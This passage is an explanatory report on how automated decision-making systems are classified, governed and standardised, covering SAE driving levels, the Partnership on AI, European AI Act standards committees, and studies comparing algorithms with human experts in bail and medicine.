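# Industry best practice for AI systems that replace human decision-making

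## When a machine decides instead of a person

AI systems now make some decisions that people used to make, in driving, medicine, insurance, lending and the management of work. A decision is automated when software sets the outcome and no person meaningfully weighs it before it takes effect. Industry best practice consists of the methods that companies, researchers, civil society groups and standards bodies recommend for keeping such systems safe and in line with what the people subject to their decisions want and consider right. Most of it has no legal force of its own. It matters most for consequential decisions, those that change someone's safety, health, liberty, job, money, housing or access to services.

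On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child in Santa Monica, California. According to the US road safety regulator's file on the crash, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV during drop-off time at an elementary school less than two blocks away. The car had no safety operator aboard. According to Waymo, as reported in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. The car braked without human approval, which nobody could have given in time.

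In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for a system that reads screening mammograms. If the system classes an exam as clearly normal, it can report that result without a radiologist looking at the images. At least one radiologist still reads all remaining exams, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. The system could spare radiologists many readings, because European programmes read every mammogram twice and Vara estimates that about 97% turn out normal, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Vara's system was the first certified to clear mammograms alone, but *AI Enters the Radiology Department* covered an earlier European approval for ChestLink, which does something similar with chest X-rays.

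Account suspensions are more mundane. Suppose a delivery platform runs fraud-detection software over its couriers' trips. One courier's cancelled orders cross a threshold, the software locks the account, and the courier finds out when the login fails. Quite possibly no one at the company looks at the file unless the courier complains. The platform is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people or in their surroundings. The developer, which built the software, may be a different firm. Affected people, such as the courier, are those who bear the outcome of a decision, whether or not they use the system. They also include the child in Santa Monica, who was not a passenger.

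### From advice to automation

The usual contrast is with decision support, where software informs or recommends and a person decides. Real systems fall all along the line between the two. The best-known way of marking off that line comes from three researchers who studied how people work with machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wanted an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far. They split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For the choice of action they used a ten-step scale, which Sheridan had first drawn up with William Verplank in the 1970s:

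1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only when its own rules call for that.
10. It acts and takes no account of the person at all.

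Up to level 5, nothing happens until a person acts, but from level 6 on, the system can proceed without a response. Decision support therefore formally ends at level 5, although a reviewer (the person assigned to check, approve or overturn a system's decisions) who carefully studies each case during a level 6 veto period is still deciding. One product can also operate at several levels. For example, Vara's system acts alone on clearly normal exams and passes the rest to a radiologist, a step known as deferral.

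Parasuraman and colleagues also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", a point that much later guidance depends on. If software clears the easy nine tenths of exams, a radiologist who reads only the rest has a different job from one who reads everything, with a different mix of cases and different ways to go wrong.

### The driving levels

Carmakers and regulators use a separate scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) through driver assistance, partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5 (full automation). SAE, an association of engineers, wrote this version jointly with ISO, the international standards body.

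The important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, explained it in SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). A Level 2 system may steer, accelerate and brake, but it does not fully detect and respond to what happens on the road, so the person in the driver's seat is still driving. That person must watch at all times and take over with or without notice. Wendling put General Motors' hands-free Super Cruise at Level 2. A Level 3 system does all the driving while it is on. It must handle every time-critical situation itself before it may hand control back to a "fallback-ready user". A Level 4 system must also bring the car to a safe state without help. A Level 3 car might manage that when there is a shoulder to pull onto, but it can't guarantee it on a bridge without one. Carmakers advertise "Level 2-plus" features, but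 Wendling said there are "no in-betweens" in the levels.

Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes features by when the driver needs to drive. With some features, the driver has to take over when prompted in order to stay safe. With others, the driver needs to drive only to reach the destination, and with others, not at all.

Two rules in J3016 limit what an affected person can learn from a level. The committee assigned levels by the role that a design gives to the human, not by what the human does. A driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has what SAE International calls "the role of driver". The committee also left out automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars, because it intervenes for a moment and does not take over the driving. But the software in those cars still brakes without waiting for a person, as it does in a Waymo. A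 level therefore shows who holds the job of driver but not who weighed a particular decision. The levels also do not rank safety. *Automated Driving*, an early SAE summary, described them as "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

A small difference in how a person helps a car remotely can change the car's level. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in a control room steers it around with a joystick, that is remote driving and the car counts as Level 3. If the same person sends instructions and the car does the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance and the car counts as Level 4.

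### In, on and over the loop

Outside driving, people more often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, each decision waits for a person to act. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can step in. Writers use "over the loop" less consistently. Some mean a supervisor who can take control, which is hard to distinguish from "on the loop". Others mean someone who sets the system's limits, reviews its results in bulk and can withdraw it, but never handles individual cases. The terms often appear without a definition, though the meaning is sometimes clear from context, as when the Danish radiologist Louis Plesner, in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), spoke of AI tools that provide a normal chest X-ray report "without a human in-the-loop".

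When a deployer promises that a human is in the loop, it is much less clear whether the machine is deciding instead of a person. The phrase means that a person has a place in the process, but it doesn't specify how much time they have, what they can see or whether they may refuse.

### Recommendations that settle the outcome

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, based partly on a study of 900 patients. The software tells the doctor either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* reported that it was the first device that did not need a clinician to also interpret the image or results, so providers who do not normally work in eye care can use it. A general practitioner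 who gets "rescreen in 12 months" has little basis for disagreeing, so the software in effect decides whether the patient is referred.

Workload can have the same effect even when the reviewer is an expert. Someone who must review 400 flagged accounts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If approving takes one click and overruling takes a written justification, the software's answer will usually stand. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, also makes reviewers less likely to overrule it. The software's influence is harder to spot when it filters the options. At level 3 of the ten-step scale, the person makes a real choice, but only among the options the software left in, so a job applicant it dropped from the shortlist is ruled out before anyone chooses.

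Affected people can rarely tell which of these things happened to them. *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes the case of Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle with a painful spinal condition. Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, refused to cover a steroid injection in his planned treatment. His doctors sent more documentation and asked twice more. After the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had made the decision, under a pilot programme in six states. Classifying such a denial requires knowing what any clinician did with the file. The software supported a decision if a clinician read the records and reached the same view, but the denial was automated if a clinician merely signed it off to get through a queue.

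Agreement rates alone will not settle the matter. A reviewer who approves 99% of a system's outputs may be careless, or the system may be right 99% of the time. A better question is whether the outcome would have changed had the software been wrong, and a deployer can test that by slipping known errors into the queue. (European data protection law has its own test, which turns on whether a decision rests solely on automated processing.)

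### The Partnership on AI and its questions

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit announced in September 2016, greatly influenced the wording now used for this subject. According to its *About Us* page, researchers from Apple, Amazon, DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft founded it. Six board members from non-profits joined in 2017, making it a multi-stakeholder consortium, a body in which companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments write guidance together. Dues from member companies fund part of its work, and foundations and other grants fund the rest.

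The Partnership made "Safety-Critical AI" the first of its six themes, with healthcare and transport as its leading examples. It wrote that where AI tools "supplement or replace human decision-making", they must be "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with the ethics and preferences" of the people their actions influence. The word "supplement" extends the requirement to decision-support tools, which is sensible because a recommendation can easily determine the final decision. The requirement also covers everyone a system influences, including pedestrians and patients as well as paying customers.

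A working group took up the theme, with Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft as co-chairs. Partnership on AI's *"Safety-Critical AI" Working Group launches in San Francisco* mentions a toolkit for engineers and a review of existing safety-critical systems among its possible projects. The group's charter, Partnership on AI's *Safety-Critical AI*, consists largely of questions:

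- Who gets to decide what counts as "safe"?
- By what process should a system's makers pick the safety limits and values they build in, and what say should users or regulators have?
- Which design and training processes lead to safe systems?
- What counts as a sufficient measure of success, and can measurement itself push others to work on safety?
- What part should certification, training and safety factors play?

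The charter also changes the Partnership's original wording slightly, replacing "ethics and preferences" with "ethics, needs, and normative expectations". Preferences, needs and expectations can differ, and the charter does not rank them. A woman might prefer that a radiologist look at her mammogram, need above all that a person or a machine finds the cancer, and expect as a matter of right to be told how the reading was done.

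The Santa Monica crash shows why the group put the definition of "safe" first. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), Waymo said that in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at roughly 14 miles per hour, whereas its car did so at under 6. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children and double-parked vehicles around. Waymo's comparison covers the last second or so, while NHTSA's investigation also covers the speed the car chose before the child appeared. A car could brake better than any human and still have been going too fast, so whether it counts as safe depends on who chooses the measure.

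The working group also hoped to apply successes from one field to others. This is probably harder than it sounds, because a collision is visible at once and somebody records it, while anyone who could count a wrongful account suspension may never learn of it.

### What each kind of document can compel

Companies often cite different forms of guidance on automated decisions as if they had equal authority. A best practice is a method that practitioners have agreed to recommend. A standard is a document of requirements or guidance that a recognised body adopts through a formal consensus procedure. Laws and regulations bind whoever they cover. A certificate records that a product or organisation passed a conformity assessment, in which the maker or an outside body checks it against stated requirements.

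| Form | Example | What it can compel | What it cannot compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The Partnership on AI's 2023 guidance on deploying foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) | Nothing by itself; peers and the public can apply pressure | Adoption, even by the companies that helped to write it |
| Standard | J3016, the driving levels | Nothing by itself; a law or contract that refers to it can make it binding | Use of its terms, or a safe design |
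| Law or regulation | The US order that requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles | The conduct it specifies, here a report to the regulator | Good judgement in situations that its rules do not cover |
| Certificate | The CE certificate for Vara's mammogram system | Nothing by itself; a law can bar sales without one | A hospital's decision to use the product |

The documents' names are a poor guide to how binding they are. SAE files J3016 as a "Recommended Practice" but also cites it as a standard, and Wendling called it "a convention". iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE text, states that its use is "entirely voluntary".

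Voluntary documents can gain force when an authority adopts them. The US Department of Transportation used the six levels from SAE's J3016 in its federal policy on automated vehicles, which according to Heavy Duty Trucking made J3016 the de facto global standard. Wendling noted that Germany had gone further by writing into law that a Level 3 car may not hand control to its user in a time-critical emergency.

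In the Waymo case, the order required the company to disclose the crash but did not specify how slowly its cars should pass a school. Waymo told NHTSA about the crash on the day it happened. Five days later it filed the required report, and NHTSA opened its investigation the same day.

A certificate's force comes from the law behind it. A CE mark attests that a medical device meets European health and safety requirements, and it lets the maker sell the device across the EU and some neighbouring countries. The mark also applies to a product under particular conditions. AuntMinnieEurope reported that a monitoring system is central to Vara's certification, and that it sets each screening site's operating point (the threshold at which the software may clear an exam alone) and then tracks changes in the site's mammography hardware.

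## How consortia and standards bodies write best practice

The documents on automated decisions that companies follow and are certified against come mostly from formal standards committees, alliances within one industry, consortia such as the Partnership on AI, and government agencies that collect others' views. These groups' methods differ mainly in who can block a text and how much of the drafting outsiders can watch.

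### A consortium drafts guidance

The Partnership on AI wrote its guidance on deploying foundation models in 2023 through a working group of people from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The steering committee of the Partnership's safety-critical AI programme oversaw the group. The Partnership published the guidance in October 2023 and invited public comment until January 2024. A company that uses the guidance states its model's capabilities and release plan, and gets a list of matching practices. The developer of a very capable model, for instance, is advised to start with restricted access and widen it in stages.

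This process has no formal ballots like those of a standards committee. A member that dislikes a passage can argue against it in the working group and ignore it afterwards. This probably makes drafting faster, since companies have less reason to argue over wording that does not bind them.

After publishing guidance, the Partnership on AI asks organisations how the guidance worked in practice. It has done this most extensively for its framework on synthetic media (images, audio and video made with AI), for which it says 18 supporting organisations submitted case studies. For foundation models, it published a progress report on how model providers document the effects of their models after release. Case studies can show where advice that seemed sensible failed in practice, but the supporting organisations write their own and include only what they are willing to disclose.

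### Committees and ballots

SC 42 is the AI committee that ISO runs jointly with its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC. Its members are national standards bodies, which send experts to the working groups and cast their countries' votes. A document usually passes through these stages:

1. Proposal: members vote on whether to start, and several of them must promise to supply experts.
2. Working draft: a working group writes the text.
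3. Committee draft: the national bodies comment, and the working group revises.
4. Draft international standard: the national bodies vote and comment again, normally for twelve weeks.
5. Final draft: the national bodies vote yes or no. ISO can skip this stage if the previous ballot went well.
6. Publication.

A draft passes the fourth stage if two thirds of the active members voting approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions don't count. If 30 active members vote and 8 vote no, the draft fails, even though 22 countries (73%) voted for it.

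The standards process is slow. One of the committee's drafts covers logging, the records that a deployer needs to reconstruct a disputed decision. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), ISO registered that draft on 17 September 2025 but scheduled the three-month ballot to open on 18 November, after translation. SC 42's guidance on human oversight was then in its final ballot, and its framework for reporting AI incidents was at an earlier stage.

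Standards bodies say they work by consensus, which ISO and the IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity, so a lone objector can lose, and much depends on whether the chair thinks the objector represents an important interest. A working group could settle a dispute between two software companies this way without much trouble, but it is harder to see how the definition protects people who have no representative in the group to sustain an objection.

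### The European route

The European counterpart of SC 42 is JTC 21, which two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up in June 2021. iTeh's *CEN/CLC/JTC 21* reproduces its remit, which includes considering international standards for adoption in Europe. JTC 21's most important job is to write harmonised standards for the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. These are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is then presumed to meet the legal duties it covers.

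The European Commission starts the process with a formal request. It sent the first one for AI in May 2023 and an amended version in 2025, covering subjects such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy for systems the Act classes as high-risk. JTC 21's working groups then draft the texts. CEN and CENELEC put each draft out to public enquiry, where anyone interested can comment through a national standards body. Their national members normally hold a formal vote afterwards. The Commission assesses the finished standard and decides whether to cite it.

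Commission officials also follow the drafting. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered as observers and counsellors in JTC 21. They advise on the law but do not write the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each covered.

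The Commission also considered ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. It decided that following the standard would not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management, because "risk" has different meanings in the standard and the Act, and the two management systems have different aims. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own text, draft 18286. Its working group agreed on the draft unanimously on 14 October 2025, and the public enquiry ran until 22 January 2026.

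By then JTC 21 was far behind schedule. According to ETUC, the board that supervises its work adopted emergency measures in October 2025. These allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a standard without the formal vote if the public enquiry ended in a positive vote. The board also asked for small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish the six most delayed drafts before showing them to the wider working groups. Some experts in those groups objected, and JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan to address their concerns.

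The objection is understandable, because the measures removed a stage at which national bodies could still say no and moved some of the writing into groups that newcomers could not easily join. Waiting would also have caused problems, because companies needed the standards before their legal duties began. The European Commission said it might issue its own guidance to fill the gap.

### A sector alliance and a government agency

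Hospitals in the United States have had a different source of advice. The Coalition for Health AI is an alliance of health systems, technology companies, universities and patient advocates. In September 2025 it published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations. The guidance has seven elements:

- policies and governance
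- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continued monitoring of quality
- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

The two bodies presented it as a first instalment, with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification programme to follow. No hospital had to adopt it when it was released. But the Joint Commission has unusual leverage, because Medicare accepts its accreditation as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for taking part in Medicare. If the Joint Commission made the AI guidance part of accreditation, most hospitals would have little choice but to follow it.

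This kind of alliance writes for deployers whose work it knows, so its guidance can be more specific than SC 42's. Its members are mainly healthcare providers and their suppliers, although patients bear the consequences.

Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, to write the AI Risk Management Framework. NIST asked for information in 2021, published two drafts in 2022 and released the first version in January 2023. It held workshops along the way and received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations. The framework is voluntary.

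The framework sorts the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The delivery platform whose fraud software locks a courier's account would govern by naming the people who answer for the software and setting its rules. It would map by working out who uses the software and whom it can harm, including couriers, who lose a day's income when their accounts are locked. It would measure by testing the software and counting wrongful locks. It would manage by acting on what it found, perhaps by raising the threshold or switching off automatic locking. The platform has to choose an acceptable rate of wrongful locks itself, because the framework does not set one.

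NIST posted the comments it received on its AI Risk Management Framework, so a reader can compare what a company asked for with what the agency wrote. The weakness of this route is that a later administration can rewrite the text, even after 240 organisations have contributed to it. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

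### Who takes part, and who pays

The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists 141 partners. Roughly 25 are companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The rest are mostly universities, charities, media organisations, foundations and professional bodies. But the Partnership says companies supplied 53% of its revenue and philanthropy 47%. Jerremy Holland, a research director at Apple, chairs the board. In 2025 the board added Christina Colclough, who advises trade unions on technology, and a member from Google DeepMind.

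The Partnership's long list of partners does not show how much influence the smaller ones have. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It said that it had learned from discussions there, but had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw civil society's role in the Partnership shrinking. The two also differed over facial recognition, which Access Now wanted to ban for mass surveillance. Neither Access Now nor the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which once helped to lead the safety-critical AI group, is on the current list of partners, though the list does not show why an organisation left.

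One resignation is weak evidence about 141 partners, and some groups with similar concerns have stayed, including the American Civil Liberties Union. But Access Now's complaint was about influence, which membership figures don't measure. Rebutting it would require examples of companies changing a product or dropping a plan because of what a civil society partner said.

For JTC 21 even the membership figures are in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other online sources for people who said they took part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 of them:

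| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of participants. The Commission seemed to accept the general picture in January 2025, when it told the Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". The European Commission (2025) added that fundamental rights experts and stakeholder organisations were far more active here than in other areas of product safety.

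A year later the Commission gave the Ombudsman a different figure, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had sent to participants in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

Both figures could have been reported honestly. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, put JTC 21 at more than 300 experts, so the Observatory found fewer than half of them, and people who advertise their committee work online may not be typical. How to classify consultants is a larger problem. The Observatory counted them with industry, reasoning that someone pays them. If the questionnaire let consultants call themselves independent, and if the 29 people in the last row work for public authorities and similar bodies, then 89 of the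 143 people on the Observatory's list (62%) would fall outside industry.

Outsiders cannot find out which reading is right. The questionnaire's results are on an online platform that requires a login. The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the European Commission said it held no official statistics of its own.

The Observatory's interviews support its stronger claim, that the largest technology companies dominate the committee, better than its count does. More than half of the corporate representatives it found were from European companies. Nearly a quarter, about a dozen people, were from American companies, and about as many people came from civil society. At the time, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four representatives each, and Amazon had two.

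Interviewees described how a few companies could still decide the outcome of a meeting. A company with offices in several countries can join the national standards body in each and send experts through all of them. Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, recalled experts from different countries who worked for the same company defending each other's comments. Another participant, who spoke anonymously, had watched people from seven countries agree and concluded that "they all have the same line manager". Because the process runs on consensus, agreement among people from seven countries looks like broad support.

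Companies also benefit from bringing their own draft text. Drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, according to Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant. A firm with an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the firm has to change.

### The cost of a seat

In principle, outsiders can help write the standards. James Davenport, who convenes JTC 21's working group on engineering, appealed for more help in his slide deck *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, telling readers to ask their national standards body to nominate them. But the national body may charge a membership fee, and the work takes years of meetings. ITU found that civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to engage. It put attendance by the largest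 technology companies' staff at up to 80 hours a week, which is unlikely to be typical of one person but illustrates how much more time these companies can commit.

The EU pays four organisations to take part in standardisation on behalf of interests that could not otherwise afford it. The European Commission gave these average yearly grants, which cover all standards work and not only AI:

| Organisation | Whom it represents | Yearly grant | Role in JTC 21 |
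|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Smaller firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk and quality management |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Small Business Standards runs the group that drafts several of the main standards for the AI Act, and ANEC follows all of them. Equinet, which links Europe's equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. But the Commission conceded that the funded organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process and with how the standards bodies govern themselves.

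These bodies include organisations that represent only some of the people affected by automated decisions. Consumer groups have a mandate from consumers, which does not extend to pedestrians who encounter driverless cars. Trade unions speak for their members, but many couriers have no union. The American consortium has a similar gap, as very few of the Partnership's 141 partners are membership organisations of affected people. United for Respect, which organises retail workers, is a rare example. Most of the others bring valuable expertise about affected people, but those people did not choose them and cannot remove them.

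A public body that sets the rules can require a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission, elected two co-chairs in November 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that one represents commercial views and the other non-commercial views. JTC 21 has no such division, and its participants' code of conduct makes it hard to see the current balance.

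### Secrecy, paywalls and the Ombudsman

That code commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation" of others without their consent when they use what they heard in meetings. Working documents must stay within the cooperating bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests.

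Its legal argument rested on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016, in *James Elliott Construction*, the court held that the Commission must monitor the making of harmonised standards in detail. In March 2024, it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits had brought the 2024 case after the Commission refused to release standards they wanted. Standards organisations usually sell their documents and hold copyright in them, but the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure, as Euronews (2024) reported.

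The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that following a harmonised standard can in practice be a company's only way to show that it complies. She also questioned the Commission's earlier statement that it was not responsible for the content that standards organisations produce or for how they produce it.

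The Commission accepted in its reply that it must monitor the process and check the result, but it read the 2024 judgment narrowly. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and no standard for the AI Act had yet been cited. It said the ruling therefore did not cover drafts, minutes or agendas, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also pointed to safeguards at the end of the process, namely its own review and the right of the European Parliament and member states to object to a standard.

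On this reading, the public gains a right to see the text once it is finished. Before that, an outsider's main opportunity is the public enquiry, which comes after the working group has settled most of its arguments. In April 2026, Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had taken no position on minutes, agendas and lists of participants, and she asked for a meeting about what the Commission could require.

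*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records Ombudsman Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026, which found no maladministration by the Commission. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's involvement. She still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

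The suggestions do not bind the Commission. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that the Commission does not run, but it has some leverage over them because it pays them, requests the standards and decides whether to cite those standards.

### What industry brings

There is a strong case for involving companies in writing standards, and the European Commission has made it. Turning a legal duty into a technical requirement takes people who know how the systems work. Companies are also the main users of the standards, and a standard they cannot apply protects nobody. A logging requirement, for example, has to be written by people who know what a system can record, how much storage that takes, and which records would let an investigator reconstruct a decision. Most of those people work for developers.

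For the same reason, the Commission rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict. Under such a rule, JTC 21 would lose every expert whose employer makes AI systems. That is a good argument against excluding conflicted experts, but a committee could keep them and still publish who employs them. The Commission answered that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN and CENELEC's business model.

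The AI Act also requires that the risk remaining in a high-risk system be "acceptable", but engineers have no special authority on how many wrongful refusals are acceptable to the people refused. Harmonised standards previously covered matters such as the flammability of toys. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC says that with the AI Act, the EU is using them for fundamental rights for the first time. In Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation, she asked how anyone can "technically translate human rights into standards".

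The committees often avoid the question by prescribing a process. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than on outcomes, and that this makes outcomes harder to enforce. As a result, Shrishak said, a company can carry out every step the standard lists for detecting and reducing bias and comply with the law, but "the harm may still be there".

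Critics disagree about the remedy. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed that EU law name subjects on which legislation may not rely on standards, including the definition of ethical values and of fundamental rights. This would keep value judgements with legislators, but someone would still have to decide where technical questions end and value judgements begin. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested instead that the Commission could write common specifications, its own binding substitute for a standard, on whatever JTC 21 leaves out, and that a benchmarking institute could take up questions the committee avoids or answers badly. This would let the committee's experts decide first, but it depends on the Commission being willing to overrule them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans for common specifications but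 would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). The proposal aims to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

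## Deciding whether a decision should be automated

Before any of these standards apply, a deployer has to choose whether software should make the decision. The case for automating decisions began in psychology, long before modern AI.

### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' forecasts about people with forecasts made by a formula, on questions such as how well students would do at college or whether prisoners would reoffend on parole. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better. In one of these studies, college counsellors who interviewed new students and read their files predicted grades no better overall than a formula that used only high school rank and an aptitude test score.

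*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 comparisons between experts and formulas in medicine and psychology. The formula did clearly better in 63 and the experts in 8, while 65 were roughly tied. On average, the formula was about 10% more accurate. Its average advantage held even against experienced experts, and experts did relatively worse when they had interview material. When the two are about equally accurate, the formula is still preferable because it usually costs less to run.

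Consistency is probably part of the explanation. A formula gives the same answer for the same facts, whereas a defendant's demeanour may sway a judge, as the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* points out.

Meehl also described an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that the man has just broken his leg, the friend should overrule the formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) warned that experts who are free to overrule a formula find too many such exceptions.

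### The bail studies and the missing outcomes

These comparisons mostly tested forecasts, and a better forecast does not guarantee a better decision. Bail decisions allow a closer test. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, based largely on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict from age, current charge and criminal record who would fail to appear in court.

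In simulations, the model could jail as many people as the judges did and cut failures to appear in court by up to 24.7%, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no change in failures to appear. The judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released did not come back.

Any such comparison is difficult because the records show how a defendant behaved only if a judge released the defendant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, described encountering it while advising a company that made very small loans. If the software would have refused a loan that an officer approved, the repayment record showed which decision was right, but if it would have approved a loan that an officer refused, there was no repayment record to check.

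Assuming that refused applicants resemble approved ones with the same paperwork is risky, because the officer may have noticed something that nobody wrote down.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences in strictness between judges who see similar cases. Suppose lenient judges release 85 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The researchers know how the 85 behaved after release, so they can let the model choose 15 of them to jail. The model and the strict judges have then each released 70, and the researchers can compare failures to appear without estimating how any jailed defendant would have behaved. The model did better in this kind of comparison. But the method only works for a model that is stricter than the lenient judges, and the headline figures still depend on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved.

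Judges may also care about things the model left out, such as violence or a defendant's job. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reported economist Ashesh Rambachan's finding that the decisions of at least 32% of New York City judges were "inconsistent with expected utility maximization", meaning roughly that no consistent weighing of the risks would explain their choices. The finding makes it less likely that these judges were pursuing other goals well.

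A more recent comparison was less favourable to the machine. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) analysed interim data from a randomised trial of 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a randomly selected half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, based on the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on their age and criminal history.

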